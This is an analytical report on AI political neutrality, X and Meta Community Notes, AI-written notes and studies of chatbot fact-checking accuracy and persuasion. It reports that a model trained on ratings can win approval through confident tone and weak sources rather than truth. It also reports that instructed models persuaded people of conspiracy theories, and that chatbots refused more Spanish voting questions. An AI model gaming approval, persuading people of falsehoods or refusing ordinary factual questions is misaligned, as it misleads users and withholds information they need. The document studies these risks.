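Balance can mislead people about facts. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff studied how American newspapers covered climate change from 1988 to 2002. About 53% of the articles they sampled gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that it is entirely natural, although scientists overwhelmingly supported the first. The reporters may have been trying to be fair, but readers would have come away thinking that scientists were evenly divided.

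The companies can reply that their rules allow for this. Anthropic wants several perspectives only where consensus is lacking, and OpenAI wants the attention each view gets to match its support. These rules answer the objection as written, but the scores companies choose to improve may matter more than the wording. One of Anthropic's secondary measures was how often an answer acknowledged opposing views, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at 46%. A company that trained its models to raise that number would get more answers that mention opposing views, even where the evidence doesn't support any.

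Defenders of balance also worry about the opposite mistake, announcing a consensus too early. In February 2021 Facebook began removing claims that COVID-19 was man-made. It stopped in May, after scientists called for a proper investigation and President Biden ordered one. A chatbot with the same rule would have told people for three months that an open question was settled. Because false balance sounds fair and false certainty sounds well informed, readers can't easily detect either mistake from the answer alone.

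A model can answer some contested questions better by separating facts from value judgments. If a user asks whether immigrants commit more crime in the United States, the model can report that most studies find immigrants offend at lower rates than people born there, add that the data on illegal immigrants are weaker, and leave the user to decide what immigration policy should be. This works less well if the user wants to know whether immigration is good for the country, because the model must first choose which facts are relevant.

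### Who counts as an expert

A rule that tells a model to defer to evidence or consensus requires someone to decide whose work counts. Epidemiologists are an obvious choice on vaccine safety. But on the effects of closing schools, epidemiologists, economists and teachers are each experts on part of the question and might give different answers. Critics on the right also argue that universities and large news organisations lean left, so a model that defers to them will lean left too. xAI responded to this worry by instructing its model to treat media viewpoints as biased.

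Judging a report by its publisher's political slant is not a very good rule, because it replaces one presumption with another. A newspaper with a slant can still publish an accurate report. A better rule would have the model describe the evidence itself: how many studies there are, what they measured and whether anyone has repeated them. A reader who distrusts universities can then at least argue with the studies. Models make mistakes when they summarise evidence, so this rule depends on their accuracy.

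Accountability is a further problem. Anthropic's constitution compares Claude's reticence about politics to that of "most professionals interacting with the public". The Integrity Institute, an organisation of people who have worked on platform safety, objects in its *Claude's AI Constitution Series* that people trust professionals because someone can punish them for bad judgement, whereas Claude has "no license to revoke". A doctor who gave patients false information about vaccines could lose the right to practise, but if Claude gave a user the same information, the user's main remedy would be to complain to Anthropic.

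Anthropic still decides whether a complaint is right, even though customers can leave, it has published its rules, and outsiders can run its bias test themselves. Those checks are stronger than anything Grok's users had before May 2025.

### Can a model be neutral at all?

Fisher, Appel, Park and colleagues argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) that no model can be fully neutral. Their technical reason is that people write the training data, choose what to include and decide which answers to reward, and each step brings in somebody's views. Their conceptual reason is that people judge neutrality from their own political views, so an answer that seems centrist to a Swedish voter may look far to the left to a voter in Texas.

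Refusing to answer doesn't solve this, because a chatbot that refuses every question about an election result helps whoever benefits from doubt about it. The philosopher Alan Montefiore described a similar case, in which two children ask their father to settle a quarrel. The father knows that if he stays out of it, the stronger child will win.

A model also has to choose what to mention. In February 2025, OpenAI revised the Model Spec so that ChatGPT could engage with more controversial topics. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* called it naive or disingenuous to think that "important context" could be separated from controversy. An answer about gun laws might mention suicides, burglaries or the Second Amendment, and no selection or order of these will seem neutral to everyone.

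Fisher and colleagues borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and describe eight ways companies can still get closer to it. For example, a model can decline a question, avoid taking a position, or set out the range of reasonable views. It can also disclose its slant so that users can allow for it. The best approach depends on the question. Setting out several views suits a question about tax rates, but not one about who won an election.

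One of the co-authors, Ruth Appel, also worked on Anthropic's paired test. *Political Even-handedness Evaluation V1* (Shen, Appel and colleagues, 2025) makes the test's code and data public. The test fits the idea of approximation. Anthropic wrote that measuring more dimensions of even-handedness would make any model less likely to pass, so it chose a number that models could realistically satisfy. A score of 99% therefore means that a model is nearly even-handed by that definition.

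The argument is stronger against claims of perfect neutrality than against the aim of being fair. No referee is perfectly impartial, but teams can still tell a decent one from one who has taken a bribe. Llama 4's 66% and Gemini's 97% probably reflect a real difference, even though nobody can define what a perfect score would mean. A factual answer also need not be partisan just because neutrality is impossible. A model can accurately report that Joe Biden received about seven million more votes than Donald Trump in 2020 without having a neutral view of either man.

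The last of the eight approaches is for a country to have many models with different, openly stated leanings, much as it has left-wing and right-wing newspapers, instead of making each model neutral. No single owner could then change overnight what a large share of the public reads, as Musk can. Readers could also compare answers. But many people would probably choose the model that agreed with them, and Republicans and Democrats might then get different answers about who had won an election.

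## Letting people who disagree decide together

Supporters of bridging want a verdict to stand only when people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Each side can then block a verdict it considers unfair, so nobody has to trust an official, a company or a panel of experts. Each side also has to convince the other to get a verdict accepted, which neither would have to do if Republicans and Democrats each used a chatbot that agreed with them.

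The argument is mainly about legitimacy. A conservative who thinks that fact-checkers lean left has more reason to accept a correction if other conservatives approved it. In the dispute over Australia's bill, the right distrusted the regulator and the Greens distrusted Elon Musk. A bridging system would not have let either the regulator or Musk rule on a post alone.

The largest such system is Community Notes on X, which began in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch. Contributors write short notes under posts they think are misleading, and other contributors rate the notes. If enough people "from different points of view" rate a note helpful, X shows it to everyone under the post, which stays up.

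### How the algorithm finds agreement

X doesn't ask contributors how they vote. The algorithm infers their viewpoints from their ratings, giving similar numbers to people who rate the same notes in the same way. *Birdwatch* (2022) set out the model, which predicts each rating as a sum:

predicted rating = overall average + rater effect + note effect + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

A "helpful" rating counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The rater effect is how generous a person is with all notes. The last term, for viewpoint, is large when the rater and the note lean strongly the same way. The note effect is the approval that generosity and shared viewpoint can't explain. As *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains, if only one camp likes a note, the viewpoint term accounts for most of the ratings and the note effect stays small. Only a large note effect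 can account for the ratings of a note that both camps like.

According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), a note appears when its effect is at least 0.40, its viewpoint is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes some further checks. A note with an effect of −0.08 or lower is labelled "not helpful". Notes in between are labelled "needs more ratings".

Suppose the overall average is 0.3, all raters are equally generous (a rater effect of 0), and viewpoints are −1 for raters on the left and +1 for those on the right. Two notes each get 40 ratings, 32 of them "helpful".

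| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing raters | 32 helpful | 16 helpful, 4 not helpful |
| Right-wing raters | 8 not helpful | 16 helpful, 4 not helpful |
| Share of "helpful" ratings | 80% | 80% |
| Note's viewpoint | −0.5 | 0 |
| Note effect that fits the ratings | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Note effect after the penalty | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| Result | Hidden | Shown |

For Note A, the model predicts 0.3 + 0 + 0.2 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1 for a left-wing rater and 0.3 + 0 + 0.2 + (1 × −0.5) = 0 for a right-wing rater. Both predictions match the ratings they gave. A majority vote would have published both notes.

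The penalty keeps a note from succeeding on a few lucky ratings. Laprevotte calculates that it works like adding about nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness to every note. With only ten ratings in the same proportions, Note B would score 0.26 and stay hidden, and it would need 36 ratings to appear.

The inferred viewpoints seem to correspond to politics. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) compared them with the politicians users followed in 13 countries and found that they tracked the main political divide in each. In the United States, about 95% of the notes on posts by Republican members of Congress fell on one side of zero, and about 95% of those on Democrats' posts fell on the other.

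### Accurate, but rare and late

In a medical study of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines, 97% were entirely accurate. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the programme, cite this result in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. It is a good result for a system run by volunteers, but it covers one subject, on which raters could consult a large body of research.

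Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that, in data up to March 2025, X showed only 12% of the notes that called a post misleading. Raters rejected 3%, and the other 85% never got a verdict. In early 2025, half of the notes that X showed appeared more than 15 hours after the post. Laprevotte gives an average delay of 26 hours.

The delay undoes much of the benefit. Miller and colleagues cite one study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, and another in which notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average. But about 80% of a post's engagement typically happens before its note becomes visible, according to research that Laprevotte cites. If reposts follow the same pattern, a note that cuts later reposts by 46% would prevent only about 9% of all reposts.

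X could publish some notes sooner without lowering its standards much. Laprevotte examined 529,847 hidden notes that had passed every main check except the 0.40 score, and estimated that a third of them would pass if they got more ratings like the ones they already had. Laprevotte also tested a rule that publishes a note once its support is stronger than that of several notes X has already published. On past data, this rule added about 36,000 notes, and a separate sample of raters liked them about as much as the notes that only X's rule had published. When both rules published a note, the new rule did so a median of 0.9 hours sooner, a small gain when the wait is often 15 hours or more.

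### Which party gets more notes

A procedure that gives both camps a veto can still correct one camp more often than the other. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, studied 218,382 English-language notes that users proposed between January 2023 and June 2024. Of the 19,569 notes that became visible, 70% were on posts by Republicans, 2.3 times as many as on posts by Democrats.

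The researchers checked two other explanations for the gap. Republicans might post more, but Democrats wrote more of the posts in a random sample. Or Democrats might outnumber Republicans among the contributors and target their opponents. If so, requiring cross-party support should have narrowed the gap, but it widened, with Republicans receiving 60% of proposed notes and 70% of successful ones.

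Deleted posts could account for part of the difference. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, who found a smaller gap in the same direction, point out that left-leaning users may delete their posts more often after a note appears. Even so, the imbalance is hard to blame on biased fact-checkers, because none took part in the decisions.

### Meta replaces its American fact-checkers

Mark Zuckerberg blamed biased fact-checkers when Meta announced on 7 January 2025 that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and let users write notes instead. Under the programme, Meta reduced the reach of Facebook and Instagram posts that fact-checking organisations rated false. Meta does not reduce the reach of posts that receive notes, as Mündges (2026) points out in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*. Meta still judges some claims itself. Its *Community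 Notes PAO* confirms that the company removes misinformation likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or interference with political processes.

The programme started slowly. By September 2025 Meta had published only 6% of more than 15,000 proposed notes, according to Engadget's *Meta asks the Oversight Board to weigh in (a little)*. A year later the company reported 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 notes. It said that over 200 million Americans had seen a note in July 2026, and that notes now appeared on twice as many posts a day as American fact-checkers had labelled.

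Even if that is true, Community Notes may not be doing the old programme's work. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked up Instagram posts that the American bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3.0% carried a note, compared with 20.5% of such posts on X. The posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and about voter fraud in New York's mayoral election. AFP's choices aren't a perfect guide to which falsehoods matter most, but most people would want someone to answer a vaccine scare.

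Part of the difference comes from how each system handles copies. After a fact-checker rated one post, Meta's software could apply the label to duplicates. Mündges reports that it labelled about 49 million items in the European Union in 2025. A note covers a single post, so when someone uploads the same video again, volunteers have to start over.

Outsiders know less about Meta's notes than about X's, because X publishes its ratings and its code. When Meta's Oversight Board reviewed the company's plans to expand notes abroad, the Board received only summary figures, in confidence. The Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (March 2026) expressed "serious doubts" that notes could meaningfully address harmful misinformation, given the delays and the small number published. In September 2026 Meta began testing notes in 16 Latin American countries without yet showing them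 to the public. The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reports that the Board asked Meta to keep professional fact-checkers alongside notes.

### Notes written by AI

Adding writers to Community Notes is easier than getting raters to agree. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting AI models write notes while only humans rate them, and X adopted this system in September 2025.

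Raters have approved AI notes at a higher rate than human ones. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* covers the first seven months, when 18.0% of AI notes became visible, compared with 8.9% of human notes. On political subjects, the figures were 15.8% and 5.7%. This comparison may overstate the AI writers' advantage, since X offers them posts that users have already questioned, while humans can choose any post.

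Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, dealt with that problem by comparing AI and human notes on the same posts. Their AI system wrote 1,614 notes over three months, and humans wrote 1,332. Across 108,169 ratings, the AI notes scored about 0.10 higher on the 0-to-1 scale among both centrist and left-leaning raters, and about 0.01 higher among right-leaning raters. Raters also tended to mark the AI notes as more neutral in tone and better sourced.

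By June 2026 a single AI writer, the Community Writer, produced 52% of the notes that X showed. X's team built it using versions of Musk's model Grok. It used only 22% of the raters' work, partly because it deletes its own notes when early ratings suggest they will fail, sometimes after only three ratings. Miller and colleagues report that the combined number of human and AI notes shown each day rose by 86% in about a year.

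The Community Writer's success also creates a risk, because the more a company trains a model on ratings, the less reliably those ratings measure whether its notes are true. The developers trained one of the Community Writer's models on what people had found helpful, and they instruct another to prefer notes that are "convincing, concise, objective, and well sourced". A model can win approval by being right, but it can also win it with a calm tone and a link to a respectable website that doesn't quite support the claim, which a volunteer won't notice without opening the link.

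R Street's figures and Li and Bakker's both measure approval, so they can't rule this out. A better test would have experts check a random sample of visible notes without knowing who or what wrote them. In the meantime, bridging offers some protection, because a note with a partisan slant would have to fool raters on the other side too. It offers less protection on subjects that don't divide the parties, such as whether a particular battery is safe, because raters on both sides might accept the same confidently worded mistake. Raters who ask a chatbot to check a note before voting would weaken the protection further.

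### Asking the public to set a model's rules

Companies have also tried letting the public choose how an AI model should behave by default. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit research group, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The participants used Polis, a program that groups people by how they vote and identifies statements that every group supports. They proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

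Anthropic kept the rules that had support across the groups and left out those that split them. The rejected rules included one that put the common good above individual rights and one that put individual liberty above collective welfare. The company then trained one small model on the public's rules and another on Anthropic's. The public's model showed less bias in a test about social groups, and the two were about equally good at language and maths. Anthropic treated the exercise as research, though it later added to Claude's rules a principle from the exercise about respecting disabled people's rights.

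OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to experiment with democratic ways of setting rules for AI. In 2025 it asked more than 1,000 people from several countries to rank possible answers to sensitive questions, and compared their rankings with its Model Spec. It changed some passages as a result but rejected other changes, including one that would have let the model write tailored political content on demand. OpenAI may have had good reasons for refusing, but the participants had no vote in the decision.

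These exercises make a company's rules more legitimate, especially on questions of values, where no expert has the right answer. They help less with contested facts. The Americans in Anthropic's exercise broadly agreed that a chatbot should give balanced and objective information. A Republican and a Democrat could both vote for that rule and then disagree about whether a chatbot follows it when it says plainly that Joe Biden won the 2020 election.

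### When the camps can't agree

The main objection to bridging is that people who disagree about most things can still share a false belief. The Oversight Board worries about countries where the algorithm looks for agreement across the wrong divide. If two large parties quarrel about taxes but are both hostile to an ethnic minority, a misleading note about that minority could win support from both. The vaccine study suggests that false notes on that subject seldom get through, but it does not cover countries like these.

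There is much more evidence of the opposite failure, in which a true note gets no verdict because one camp dislikes it. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) analysed 2.3 million notes and found that X had shown 27.2% of notes about scams, compared with 9.0% about COVID-19 and vaccines, 7.4% about elections and 6.7% about immigration. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found the same pattern around four recent elections. During the 2024 American campaign, X showed 6.9% of election notes, compared with 14.7% of all notes from the same weeks.

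Some of those notes were rightly hidden, since heated subjects attract more notes that merely argue with a post. Studies that start from false posts instead of notes avoid this problem. Science Feedback's *Despite Community Notes, most content reviewed by fact-checkers in Europe goes unaddressed* looked at 894 posts on X that fact-checkers had found false or misleading around the 2024 European elections. Only 11.7% carried a note or another warning, and 68.8% showed no sign of action.

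Andreou and Sirivianos found that raters also split along a second divide, largely separate from left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. They looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely split raters by party. X had shown 71.5% of the notes that also caused little disagreement along the second divide, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. A note citing a health agency could therefore appeal to both Democrats and Republicans and still not be shown because people who distrust health agencies rejected it.

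A determined group can exploit the veto. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes, Tow Center speaks to contributors* describes how the account Shadow of Ezra posted an unsupported story about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine. A note correcting it became visible within about three hours. The account then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later the note lost its "helpful" status. The timing doesn't prove the subscribers caused this, but simulations cited by Laprevotte suggest that a coordinated 5% to 20% of raters could suppress the notes they target.

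Defenders can rightly reply that a missing note does less damage to a post's author than a wrong official verdict, since nobody has a post removed or goes to prison. But readers may still be worse off. Andreou and Sirivianos cite an experiment in which warnings on some false headlines made unlabelled ones look more accurate. If X corrects scams reliably and election rumours rarely, readers may take a missing note as a sign that a rumour is true.

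The Oversight Board recommends keeping professional fact-checkers for claims on which raters deadlock. That would fill some of this gap, but it would also bring back the arbiters many conservatives distrust, on the subjects where that distrust is strongest.

A chatbot can't wait for agreement as easily as a platform can, because it has to answer each question or openly refuse. If its answers needed approval from both camps, either camp could block a fact it disliked. A company could instead judge accuracy by the evidence, and use bridging only to choose the wording that people in both camps find fairest.

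## How accurate AI fact-checks are and what they do to beliefs

A chatbot that judges accuracy by the evidence, without waiting for both camps to agree, must judge evidence well, and people need a better reason to believe it than its confident tone. Researchers have tested both. The accuracy scores they report range from very poor to excellent, partly because some tests are much easier than others.

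### Claims that PolitiFact had already checked

In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on about 6,100 American political claims. PolitiFact, a US fact-checking organisation, had rated each claim on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The models' task was to choose the same rating as PolitiFact.

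The researchers scored the models using macro F1. For each rating, F1 combines how often the model was right when it chose that rating and how many of the claims deserving that rating it correctly labeled. Macro F1 is the average over the six ratings, and a perfect score is 1.

Standard models working from memory scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Reasoning modes, which let a model work through a problem before answering, added only 0.06 on average. Web search added 0.50 to GPT-4o's score and 0.35 to its smaller version's. Google's Gemini models did worse with search than without it, and rarely cited a page. The researchers then gave the models summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, which software picked from a database of about 24,000. GPT-4o scored 0.90 with these summaries.

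The low scores make the models look worse than they were, because a model that chose "Mostly true" when PolitiFact had chosen "Half true" got no more credit than one that chose "Pants on Fire". DeVerna and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-3, a much older model, matched PolitiFact nearly 70% of the time when it only had to choose between true and false.

The high scores are more misleading, because a model could get them by copying. Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and when the software supplied six summaries, they included the one for the claim being checked 98% of the time. Web search had a similar problem, since GPT-4o linked to the exact PolitiFact article in 46% of its fact-checks. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models can match good evidence to the right rating, but their experiment can't separate that skill from copying the rating.

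Finding an existing fact-check is still useful because old rumours keep coming back, but it only works if somebody has already checked the claim. The models in this study date from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

### Voting rules

Voting rules make a fairer test because an official source usually settles the answer, so nobody has to trust a fact-checker. In June 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, asked six newer models about voting in ten US states. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) reports that 71% of the answers to ordinary questions in English were accurate and complete. Another 16% left out something a voter might need, and 12% were outdated or wrong. GPT-5.5 did best at 89%, followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash at 84%. Grok, Claude, DeepSeek and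 Meta's Muse Spark scored between 61% and 66%. In Spanish the overall figure fell to 55%, mostly because the answers left more out.

Many errors involved rules that had recently changed. A 2025 court ruling stopped Pennsylvania from rejecting a mail ballot just because the voter had misdated the envelope or left the date off. All six models gave the old rule in at least one language.

The wording of the question also mattered. Utah asks people who vote by mail for four digits of an identification number, but in 2026 it would still count a ballot without them if the signature matched. When the researchers asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. When they asked broader questions about voting by mail, as a voter who had never heard of the rule would, only 9 of 36 answers mentioned the digits, and only 4 of those explained the signature check.

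The models did much better on leading questions that contained false or misleading claims, such as claims about past election fraud. They refuted 91% of these in English and agreed with the claim in 4 of 300 answers. De la Fuente and colleagues call this a best case because journalists had already debunked many of the claims and the models relied heavily on news coverage.

Five of the six models failed to refute the claim in a question about ballot harvesting (collecting and returning other people's ballots) in North Carolina. Some hedging may have been right, because in 2019 the state's election board threw out the result of a congressional race after evidence that people working for a Republican operative had illegally collected absentee ballots. A test that counts only refutation as correct can mark an accurate answer wrong. Another AI model graded the answers to the leading questions,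 and people reviewed only 5% of them.

A second test sampled AI answers about voting logistics in October, just before the November 2026 midterms. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of the answers were outdated or inaccurate. About 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, try to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude was wrong or outdated in one answer in three, Microsoft's Copilot in one in four, and ChatGPT in one in ten.

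Gardner, whose non-profit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the research, thinks AI systems that can't get simple facts right shouldn't be providing them. But when a system doesn't answer, voters still don't know how to vote, even though they haven't been misled. The systems responded to 32% of the voting questions in Spanish with a refusal, an error message or nothing at all, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

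Error rates were similar in the two tests but much higher in a third. Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news, and nearly 36% of their answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). An answer with nine correct facts and one mistake counts the same under this measure as one that is wrong throughout.

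Rankings of the chatbots are less reliable than the overall figures. ISD asked each question only once, and a model may answer it differently the next time. ISD also tested five of the six models through their developer interfaces, which may lack safeguards that the companies build into their apps.

In the week Anthropic sampled before the midterms, it classed about 0.51% of Claude's US conversations as specifically about elections or voting. Most users would not have run into these errors that week, but being given a wrong deadline can keep someone from voting.

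### Grok and Perplexity on X

People on X often reply to a post by asking Grok, "is this true?" In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected about 1.67 million English-language requests of this kind, sent to Grok or a bot run by the AI company Perplexity from February to September 2025.

When Grok and Perplexity rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one called the claim true and the other called it false. The researchers also had professional fact-checkers rate 100 of the posts. Grok agreed with them 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time.

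The gap between Grok and professional fact-checkers almost disappeared in a later version of the study. *Fact-check? True!* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites that version's figures for 188 posts, on which Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. This is a respectable result for Grok, but it also means that the fact-checkers' ratings were not a reliable standard for judging accuracy, because when two fact-checkers rate the same post differently, at least one of them is wrong or the post has no clear answer.

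Wack and Warren collected 47,899 newer requests to Grok, from January and February 2026. Grok gave a true or false verdict on 19,042 of the posts people asked about, and rated 51.4% of those true. The researchers had a Perplexity model judge a sample of the same posts. When it reached a conclusion, its verdicts matched 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. Renault and colleagues found much less agreement, but the two studies chose and compared posts differently, so the difference doesn't prove that the bots improved. Two models may also reach the same verdict because they found the same mistaken article.

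In this sample, Grok often gave readers little to check. Only 30.4% of its answers named a source or included a link, 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence.

Breaking news is harder for any fact-checker, because reliable reports may not exist yet. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes Grok's difficulties during the fighting of June 2025. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that Grok's answers were mixed when war broke out again in 2026, and that some of the accurate ones cited Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking service. Factnameh published 92 fact-checks and investigations in the first six weeks of that war, which gave Grok more material to draw on.

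The news site Indicator suggests that Grok may be right more often than wrong over many posts, but strongly advises against trusting it on a single fast-moving story or conflict image, where a wrong answer could mislead someone deciding whether to flee a city.

### Who marks the test

Many conservatives distrust professional fact-checkers. If PolitiFact leans left, a model that matches its ratings perfectly also leans left, and the model's score would be the same as if PolitiFact were fair.

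DeVerna and colleagues found that the GPT models mostly cited sources with high credibility ratings and left-leaning audiences. They suggest that the models or their search tools may favour the left, or that accurate sources may tend to have left-leaning audiences. The measure of political leaning can't show which explanation is right, because it was based on which party's supporters had shared links to a site on Twitter. For example, a weather service would count as left-leaning if mostly Democrats shared links to it.

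Fact-checkers also choose what to check. Only 11% of PolitiFact's articles end in "True" or "Mostly True", according to research that Wack and Warren cite. A model that called everything false would often be right about PolitiFact's claims but, judging by Grok's verdicts, wrong about half of the posts X users asked about. DeVerna and colleagues guarded against rewarding such a model by giving each of the six ratings equal weight, which a simple percentage of correct answers wouldn't do.

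### Claims that experts have not settled

A good answer to an unsettled question would describe how strong the evidence is and what might change it. The tests so far hardly measure whether models can do this. DeVerna and colleagues let models answer "Not Enough Information", but left that answer out of the main score because PolitiFact has no such rating. "Not Enough Information" might have been the best answer available for a claim about masks in March 2020.

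A mixed verdict doesn't necessarily show good judgement. Grok gave one on 20% of the posts it answered questions about. The Perplexity model that Wack and Warren used reached a conclusion on 167 of the claims in their sample that Grok had rated mixed, and it found 100 of them accurate. Perplexity may have been overconfident, or Grok may have been hedging on true claims.

A better test would be to ask models how likely unsettled claims are to be true, then compare their answers with the evidence that later emerges. About 70% of the claims a model rated 70% likely should turn out to be true. Testing models on old controversies would be quicker, but the training data for a 2026 model already includes the outcome of the mask dispute. Even the slower test would cover only questions that experts eventually settle, which excludes disputes about values.

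### How people respond to right and wrong verdicts

In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that AI fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks did. People should be less persuaded when the AI is wrong, but the evidence on whether they are is less reassuring.

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports two experiments with 705 Americans in total. Each person rated how much they trusted eight political headlines, half of them false, on a scale from 1 to 5. They then discussed each headline with a chatbot and rated it again.

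The researchers built a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot from the same model, GPT-5.1. They instructed each to take a left-wing or right-wing perspective and let it search only news sites that matched its politics, such as the Guardian or Fox News, plus fact-checkers such as Snopes. The 412 people in the first study used each chatbot for four headlines. The 293 people in the second study chose one chatbot, and 88.8% of liberals chose the left-leaning one, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

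The chatbots' verdicts were correct for 80% to 91% of true headlines and 85% to 91% of false ones, depending on the study and the chatbot. The table gives the average change in trust after each kind of verdict.

| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True (correct) | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False (wrong) | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
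| False | False (correct) | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True (wrong) | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

A wrong verdict on a true headline reduced trust by about as much as a correct one increased it. A wrong "true" verdict on a false headline had less effect, raising trust by only about a quarter to a half as much as a correct "true" verdict did on a true headline. People may have noticed weak evidence or found some of the false headlines hard to believe. An "unverifiable" verdict usually lowered trust too, although it should leave trust roughly unchanged.

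In the first study, a correct verdict on a true headline raised trust in it by an average of 0.93 points, and a wrong one lowered it by 0.96. A chatbot that always answered true or false would therefore have to be right about roughly 51% of true headlines to avoid lowering trust in them on average. The chatbots in the experiment did far better, but the researchers had configured them for fact-checking and told them to consult fact-checkers.

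In 2024, DeVerna and three co-authors tested a chatbot that fell far short of that standard. They showed people headlines with fact-checks from ChatGPT, which had no web search at the time. ChatGPT recognised most of the false headlines, but it called only 15% of the true ones true, as He and colleagues note. On average, the fact-checks did not help people tell true headlines from false ones. People believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly called them false, and believed false headlines more when it was unsure. Newer models with web search make fewer such mistakes, so the harm would probably be smaller today. But people still seem about as ready to follow a wrong verdict.

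The study by He and colleagues has some limits. Nobody rated the headlines a second time without using a chatbot, so part of the change may have come from people doing what they thought the researchers wanted. The researchers also didn't randomly assign the chatbots' wrong verdicts, which may have been more common on confusing headlines, where people would be easier to sway. People gave their second rating straight after the conversation, so the study can't show whether the effect lasted. The headlines came from fact-checkers, Reuters and the Associated Press, and all had known answers, so the results don't cover claims that experts still dispute.

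### Does it matter whose chatbot it is?

The chatbot's perceived political leaning made surprisingly little difference in He and colleagues' experiments. People lost trust in false headlines whether or not they thought the chatbot shared their politics. The one exception, in the first study, was that people gained less trust in true headlines unwelcome to their side if the chatbot seemed to be from the other side. A chatbot that seemed more moderate worked better.

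Renault and colleagues found a larger political effect with real products. Republicans and Democrats responded differently to a fact-check when told it came from Grok, but not when told it came from Perplexity. Both results can be right, because the chatbots in the study by He and colleagues had no famous owner and participants learned about them mainly from a list of news outlets, while most Americans already have an opinion of Grok's owner, Elon Musk. People who ask Grok for fact-checks are also much more likely to be Republicans, while those who ask Perplexity are more likely to be Democrats.

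People who accept or reject a verdict because of who owns the chatbot aren't judging the evidence. Accepting it because a computer seems objective is not much better. One research team thinks this trust in computers may explain why its chatbots' politics mattered so little. Such trust would also make any chatbot's mistakes more dangerous, since models often sound just as certain when they are wrong.

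### Conversations about conspiracy theories

The best evidence that people respond to an AI's reasons comes from longer conversations. In a study published in *Science* in 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked more than 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it over three rounds, answering the evidence each person had given. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker checked a sample of the model's claims and rated nearly all of them true.

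Boissin and colleagues found in 2025 that such conversations worked about as well when people thought they were talking to a human expert. The effect therefore did not depend on people seeing computers as objective, and much of it probably came from the arguments themselves.

A model can use the same skill to mislead. In a 2026 study that He and colleagues cite, Costello and seven co-authors instructed a model to argue for or against a conspiracy theory, and it was as good at increasing belief as at reducing it. Participants could not tell when the model's arguments were untrue. When the researchers told it to use only accurate information, it became much less persuasive in favour of the theories. True arguments therefore have some advantage, but only if the model's owner wants it to stick to them.

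Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that Claude was the most persuasive model on political questions and Grok the least. Telling the models to rely on information made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT substantially less so. A model's persuasiveness is therefore a poor guide to the quality of its evidence.

The conspiracy experiments are also an easy test of accuracy, because the evidence against most popular conspiracy theories is overwhelming. A model that argued as hard for one side of an open scientific question could change people's beliefs as much, and nobody could yet tell whether their new beliefs were more accurate.

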